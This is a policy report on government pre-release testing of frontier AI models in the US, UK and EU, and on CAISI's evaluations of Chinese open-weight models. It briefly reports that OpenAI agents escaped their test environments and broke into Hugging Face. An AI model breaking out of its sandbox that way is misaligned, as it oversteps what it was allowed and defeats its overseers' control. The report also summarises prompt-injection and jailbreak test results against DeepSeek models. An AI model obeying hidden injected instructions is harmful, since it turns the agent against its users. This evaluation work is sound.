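Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the system (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October, the government replied by letter that it would release nothing. The Information, which saw the letter, also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

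Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the letter. The 30 records total 60 pages. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which leaves room for definitions and general duties, but probably not for detailed procedures for testing a model or guarding its weights. Those procedures may exist elsewhere.

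Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was already approving partners for early access while it was still writing the rules. The index doesn't identify the models or give any details of the tests.

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that applies to classified information, although the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. It also claimed exemptions for presidential communications and legal advice, which don't depend on classification. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

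### CAISI's changing role

The week after the president signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources said the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. They said CAISI was still testing models internally.

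A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, answering that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a later Associated Press story from November, says that the centre had stopped making its research public and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. It is therefore fairly safe to say that publication stopped, but the accounts of who ordered the halt, and why, rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have taken sides.

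According to the Journal, some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role and publicly called for it to have more resources. White House advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had started in April, and the White House asked him to resign within days. His successor left after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also running the centre as acting director.

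The centre became CAISSI after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September made "super intelligence" the official term for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The change of name therefore gave the centre no new powers.

The change in reporting lines may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen. It is now less clear to developers which office speaks for the government on testing, and outsiders can check little about an informal arrangement.

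President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is a member. By November, the White House said the president had formally established it.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the same body, met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the president in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have independent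 board committees check their compliance by then. These steps add to the checks inside companies but do not give government testers more access.

### The dispute over secrecy

Few critics want the government to publish its hacking tests. Campus Technology acknowledges that detailed benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. The government also says its lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a public list would show attackers who had early access to a powerful model.

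Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the wider secrecy. Its columnist argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no settled safety standard to hide. He thinks the reviews are useful mainly because they show the government early what new models can do. Knowing which attacks a new model makes possible helps with both offence and defence, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

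This argument is good if the reviews exist to inform the security agencies, but poor if they should also reassure the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* assumes they should, and objects that outsiders can't check the evaluators' competence or assumptions. Outsiders also can't rule out that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed because it lacked them. The article proposes classifying the test details but publishing the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria.

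On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified answer to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The government could explain much of this without revealing any test questions. It could also publish how many days its testers get, which version of the model they receive and how it protects the weights. Some thresholds may have to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could tune a model to score just below them.

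The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular to the NSA's role. According to the paper, the order lets the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Clause (a) can be read that way, though the officials whom the director must consult provide some check. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes review and nobody outside knows.

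The federation proposes that the defence department use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud services in a similar way: outside assessors check the provider before officials authorise its use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

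It accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The centres would be independent of the developers, but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that funds much of their work. They might still catch technical errors, but would be in a weaker position to challenge the agency's priorities.

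Time is the bigger difficulty. If an assessor needed a separate week with each model, that would take about a quarter of the longest access period the order allows. The centres could avoid most of that delay by examining the NSA's benchmark and threshold between launches instead of re-testing every model. This would give them a good chance of finding a badly designed test, but they could miss a wrong verdict on a particular model.

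## Models withheld from the British institute in September 2026

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI mostly tests American companies' models. Until September 2026, it received many of them early. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for safety testing that April. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI was also well funded. The Star put AISI's government backing at £360 million and CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million, though the two figures may cover different numbers of years.

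Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

### What is on the record

Anthropic and AISI both said in writing that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter from AISI, probably the same one, which said Anthropic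 had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

The evidence for the White House's role comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. It is hard to doubt that the request was made, because officials in both governments described it.

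It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes a White House "ban" that led Anthropic to shut out British officials. On 9 September, before the request was public, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had described the company as declining to submit its model. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The news reports don't date the request, so it may have come before or after the release of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement suggests that the government had some say in who got the model, but the restriction covered everyone outside the United States and the announcement did not single out AISI.

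On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. LBC, relying on the Telegraph, credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

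In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said the government had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" fits the government's earlier position. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The speech is good evidence that the two governments reached some understanding, but Narayan did not set out any terms.

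### What AISI could still test

| Model | AISI's access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested before its release in September |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not supplied at release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear; all three launched on 22 September |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way by 12 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with safeguards off; results published on 1 December |

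The three models in the middle row came out two days before Politico's story. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly seems to have inferred this from the White House's request, since neither company had confirmed it. The British government rarely confirms whether a developer has submitted a model. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

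The reported request covered new models that the US government had not yet tested. Once a model was on public sale, AISI could presumably use it like any other customer, but with all the model's safeguards on, and by then attackers could use it too. AISI could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model outside the United States.

De Zoete played down the loss. According to Mint, he told the committee that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. This is a fair point about capabilities, because if the leading companies are close together, testing one company's best model gives a rough idea of what the others can do. It doesn't apply to safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testers would learn very little about Anthropic's filters by testing OpenAI's. It also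 holds only if at least one leading company keeps sharing its models, and the White House had asked two of them to wait.

AISI has had good access to some models since October. Narayan said it was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Gemini 4 Argon. In December, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. It is less clear whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release or ever received Mythos 5.1.

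### Who goes first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

There is a reasonable case for withholding the model. If it can find unknown flaws in common software, the first government to get it can start repairing its own networks before anyone else has the means to attack them. Each additional organisation with access also adds a place where the model or its findings could leak. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations, so a few British testers working under an existing agreement would probably have added little to that risk.

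The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". A criminal who gets hold of an American model can use it against a British hospital, which probably runs much of the same software as an American one. Early British testing can also benefit Americans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests, and a developer that fixes such a flaw fixes it for users everywhere. CEPA notes that governments do not want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

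As worded, the White House's request was for a delay, which would not necessarily have prevented AISI from testing. The official's claim about "every new frontier model" could be consistent with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, if American testers had seen that model first. But a delay can leave AISI no time to test a model before its release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Executive Order 14409 gives the US government an exclusive preview of up to 30 days, and the company may launch as soon as that ends. Giving the two governments 20 working days each, one after the other, as long as Charnock and colleagues recommend for a test, would take about eight weeks, which few developers would accept.

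The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as their institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The US government would lose its head start, but it could still ask AISI to keep any findings secret until both countries had repaired their systems.

### Two decisions outside AISI's control

AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company can always refuse access. AISI has dealt with that risk by doing useful work and earning the companies' trust. The events of September showed that a company's home government can also block access, or ask the company to refuse it. AISI had the same staff, tests and budget as in August, but these could not protect it from a decision made in Washington.

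The White House's request does not appear to have been a legal order, but the companies had seen the government place export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces those controls to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic responded to the controls by cutting off every user, inside and outside the United States. A speaker in the House of Lords complained that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

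Two weeks later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without an export licence, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported on 26 June. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) had reported that two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. By August, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the White House was deciding which organisations got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although it called participation voluntary.

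The legal basis for these controls is uncertain because the law has not settled whether foreigners' use of a model over the internet counts as an export. Reddie points out that export law deals with goods, software and technical information that cross a border, while the weights of these models stay in the United States. A developer might convince a court that such use is not an export, but the case could easily outlast the model's commercial life, and the government could meanwhile restrict the developer's next product too.

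### What Britain could do

The most complete solution would be a frontier developer in Britain, because foreign governments could not withhold its models as easily. Ministers say they are investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. But according to a white paper from the University of Surrey, competing directly with the United States and China is almost impossible, so AISI will need access to other countries' models for the foreseeable future.

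Parliament could require developers by law to give the institute their models. The British government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). In July 2025, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The chair of the Commons science committee raised the matter again on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

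A statute could specify the model version, testing time and documents that a company must provide, and fine its British business if it refused. It would be most useful against a company that is merely reluctant. It could also help a company resist an informal request from Washington to withhold a model, by letting it say that British law left it no choice. The White House would then have to use its formal powers or give way. If it used them, the statute would probably fail, because a company forced to choose between a British fine and breaking American export law would almost certainly pay the fine.

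The statute would also need unusually broad wording to cover a case like Mythos 5.1. A law about models sold in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic was not selling the model there. Parliament would have to require any company that sells something in Britain to give access to everything it builds, and the US government would probably object strongly.

In a treaty or a reciprocal testing agreement, the United States could promise to exempt AISI from any hold, or to let it test alongside American agencies. On the model of Lutnick's June letter, AISI could be included in a standing list of organisations that don't need an export licence. Such an agreement would remove the US government's obstacle but wouldn't oblige any company to share its models, so Britain would still need the companies' goodwill or a statute.

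Britain cannot offer frontier models in exchange, but its test results, difficult cyber ranges and experienced staff should be valuable to an American centre with a small budget. A narrow agreement of this kind seems more likely than a broad treaty, because Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", though a president could also abandon it more easily. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

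In April 2026, Britain said it would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). These countries could share testing methods and results, but they could not lift an American hold. They would have more influence if they all set the same conditions for selling models in their markets.

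Britain could set such a condition alone by barring companies from selling a model to British customers, or just to public bodies, until AISI had tested it. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty to hand over models, because a company would have to submit its model to AISI before earning any money from it in Britain. But a company that stayed out of the market would not have to submit anything, and Britain has less leverage than the European Union, which has a larger market and its own legal powers over developers.

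The condition would also do little to stop attackers, who can use a model in one country to break into networks in another. British companies and agencies would have to defend their networks without the model. If the model were very good at finding software flaws, Britain could be worse off than if it had let the model in untested.

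## The European Union's legal power to demand access

The European Union can fine a developer for refusing to let it test a model, which neither AISI nor the American agencies can do. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the Union's executive, whose AI Office does the work.

The Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most advanced models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to misuse them, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties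 still apply if the developer releases the weights under an open licence.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This exception probably matters little for frontier testing, because developers replace their best models quickly.

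### Articles 91, 92 and 101

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is obeying the law. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. The scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge a developer's compliance without reliable information about its models.

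Article 92 lets the office test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check a developer's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, without sending an Article 91 request first. Article 92 provides for these investigations "in particular" after the scientific panel raises a formal alert, which suggests that the office can investigate without one, although Lawfare treats the alert as a condition.

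Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may request access for either purpose "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (the European Commission's *Article 101* lists all the offences). The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost the company more than the fine.

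### Whether the power covers unreleased models

The Act doesn't clearly let the Commission evaluate models before their release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model in its last weeks of testing is still in development, and that Article 92 therefore doesn't apply to it yet.

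The Commission would have a reasonable reply, because other rules plainly apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the law. Such rules would make little sense if an unreleased model fell entirely outside the law. But a duty to notify the Commission about a model is different from a duty to let it test the model, and only a court can settle how far Article 92 extends.

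Claude Mythos 5.1 would have been harder still to reach, since Anthropic had not put it on the European market.

The office has to consult the board, adopt a decision and give the developer a deadline, and it may need to send an Article 91 request first. These steps could easily take longer than the gap between a finished model and its launch, so for pre-deployment evaluations the office will probably depend on the developer's cooperation, much as AISI and CAISI do. Its legal power is most useful after release, when attackers may already have the model.

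### What the Code of Practice requires of developers

The developers must run their own tests before release. The Act gives little detail on how, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the law. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and the Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that doesn't sign must meet its legal duties some other way.

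The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must give their evaluation teams the following resources.

| Resource | What the team gets | How precise the requirement is |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought; the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented" | "Adequate access", with technical details "as appropriate" |
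| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | "As appropriate" for the risk and the test method |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | "At least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks", as an example |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | "Adequate compute budgets", with no figure |
| Staff | People who know both AI testing and the particular risk, plus engineering support | "Adequate staffing", with no figure |

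The code also gives sample qualifications for the staff, such as a PhD or three years' work in a relevant field. The staff's elicitation must be at least state of the art and good enough to match what likely attackers could get out of the model.

The 20 days are the only number in the table and are only an example, so a developer could argue that its own risks or methods need less time. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to those three standards, so by their reading both black-box and white-box access could be "appropriate". The code does not define "adequate". It is also unclear whether "as appropriate" applies only to technical details such as activations or also to the least protected version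 of the model. If it applies to both, a developer could argue that its testers don't need a helpful-only version.

The loose wording has some advantages. A token budget fixed in 2025 would already have been too small for the long agent runs of 2026, and requiring white-box access for every minor update would waste time. But with loose wording, the AI Office must decide what is adequate in each case, which requires staff who know enough about testing to disagree with a developer.

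Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, and must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. These evaluators can't depend financially on the developer or take instructions from it on their conclusions. The developer can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which addresses the concern that it will train on the test questions.

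A developer can skip the external tests in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk. The second is when the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance "through a public call open for 20 business days", and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. This second exception is generous, since few organisations can do this work and a developer that offers poor terms may get no suitable applicants.

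AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far less than the example in the code. Anthropic may still have complied, because AISI was not its only outside tester and one of the exceptions might have applied. But the office can now compare such cases with the code's figure and ask for an explanation.

### How the AI Office would test a model

The procedural rules of July 2026 govern the office's own tests and are far more specific than Article 92. The Commission must issue a decision specifying the technical means of access, the components it wants and the deadline. It can also set minimum connection speeds. The developer must remove any constraint that would materially impede the test, such as a tight rate limit.

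The access can include the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It "may include but is not limited to all levels of access granted to employees", so if the developer's staff can use a helpful-only version, the office can ask for it too. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let its staff watch the tests.

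MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft rules already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. But Article 92 of the Act mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means", so a developer that received a demand for its weights could claim in court that the Commission's rules go further than the Act allows. The Commission would answer that access to weights is one of those further means, which seems the more natural reading. The access still has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the office would need to explain why an API was not enough.

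The Commission can hire outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, use its normal procurement procedures or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months.

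That check could be awkward because many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for or with the companies that make them. The rules require the Commission to consider such ties but don't automatically exclude anyone. The Commission will probably have to accept some experts with recent ties to one developer and keep them away from that developer's models.

### Trade secrets and security

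Developers have more reason to worry about compelled access than about voluntary access, because they can't choose the testers or set the terms. The weights may be worth billions, and the source code may show competitors how to train a similar model. An expert who studies both could take a job with a rival a year later. The rules require experts to stay independent throughout their appointment and to maintain secrecy after it ends, but they set no waiting period before an expert can join a rival.

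Switching off the developer's logs keeps the test questions private, but the developer uses those logs to notice when someone is stealing data or misusing a model. The Commission could instead keep its own logs and open them to an investigator if something went wrong.

A copy of the weights on a Commission server would also be another target for spies. The code requires its signatories to keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, and to encrypt the weights in transit and in storage. The procedural rules set no comparable technical standard for the Commission's copy. They require experts to have security protocols, and they apply the Act's general duty of confidentiality. A developer could reasonably ask for more detail before handing over the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

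American export controls could also limit the Commission's access. Copying a model's weights to a server in Europe would much more clearly be an export than letting Europeans use the model over the internet. If the US government refused a licence, the company would probably accept a European fine. The Commission could largely avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's own servers.

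The law gives developers several protections. A developer can object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified, and the Commission can end the appointment. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings, show the developer the evidence and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission must also protect business secrets in its files. Outside lawyers and technical experts who see the unredacted documents can't share those documents with the company that hired them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

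Most of these protections apply when the Commission is considering a fine, after the testers have had their access. For the test itself, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The testers would then have to trust the summary, so this would suit background documents better than evidence on which a finding depends. The Commission's rules are flexible enough to allow the first arrangement, which would answer many of the developers' objections without weakening the test much.

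### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets of requests. One went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the office's informal talks.

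Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 may have combined the two sets of replies. The code's drafters had expected only 5 to 15 developers to have duties for models with systemic risk, so probably far fewer than 30 received detailed questions about testing.

The office titled its letters "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the requests less simple than that title suggested. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product built on a model. For the models themselves, Article 91 requires an answer and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give one.

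The Commission's tone hardened in September, after the incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Union had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. She also mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take, which could make the code's vaguer terms more precise.

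The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine under these powers by early December. It could have started an evaluation privately, since Article 92 doesn't require it to announce one. It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of announcements. The Commission calls its informal compliance talks the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those talks aren't enough.

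### Whether the office could use full access

In the summer of 2026, the Commission said that the AI Office had built the structures and skills it needed to use its powers, but gave no figures for testers, computing power or money. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still working on secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office was evidently still preparing for its hardest task more than a month after it gained the right to demand access.

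Staffing was already a concern when the code came out. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They praised the office's existing staff but said there were too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended following AISI's example, because it sought out candidates in person, paid well above normal government rates and hired quickly.

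A legal right to access can make up for some of the office's shortages. If the office tests a model on the developer's servers, it needs less hardware of its own, and it can specify how fast those servers must respond. The rules don't settle who pays for the computing, which could lead to a serious dispute when a single test uses a very large token budget. The office can also use Article 91 to get the developer's test results and methods instead of rediscovering them.

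The office can't demand skilled testers as it can demand access. With employee-level access but too few skilled testers, it might run a worse test than AISI does with less access, and a developer could cite the reassuring result. The Union has a legal right to more of the inputs than Britain or the United States, but it isn't yet on an equal footing with developers.

The power may be useful even before the office is fully ready. A company that knows the office could inspect its systems has a reason to answer questions accurately and to treat its outside evaluators better. This effect depends on the company believing the office would notice a misleading answer, so it will fade if the office never tests anything.

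The office will also have to choose which models to test. A team that spent 20 business days on each model could test about a dozen a year. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it so that the strict rules cover only the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold would cost the Commission far less than hiring enough testers for hundreds of models, and would let the office spend longer on each of the most advanced models.

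## Testing open-weight models on government hardware

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who tests the model, and neither the developer nor its home government can take back downloaded copies. Several Chinese companies release their best models this way, so CAISI and AISI can test them without asking permission. The institutes still have to supply the hardware, methods and staff.

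### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation, which covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

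DeepSeek did much worse on security. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

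In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was published in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's next model.

| Model | Results published | Main finding on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
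| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; 40% on the Cybench hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, which was about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall (6 months older) and to Opus 4.6 in hacking (4 months older) |
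| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the leading American models |

Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Two of these reports came out in July, so the halt either didn't cover Chinese models or didn't take full effect at once.

To work out how many months a model lags behind American models, CAISI has to combine the model's scores on very different tests into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability.

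V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. The overall scores don't show how much the gap varied by subject. Both models got 96% on one set of maths problems, but on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

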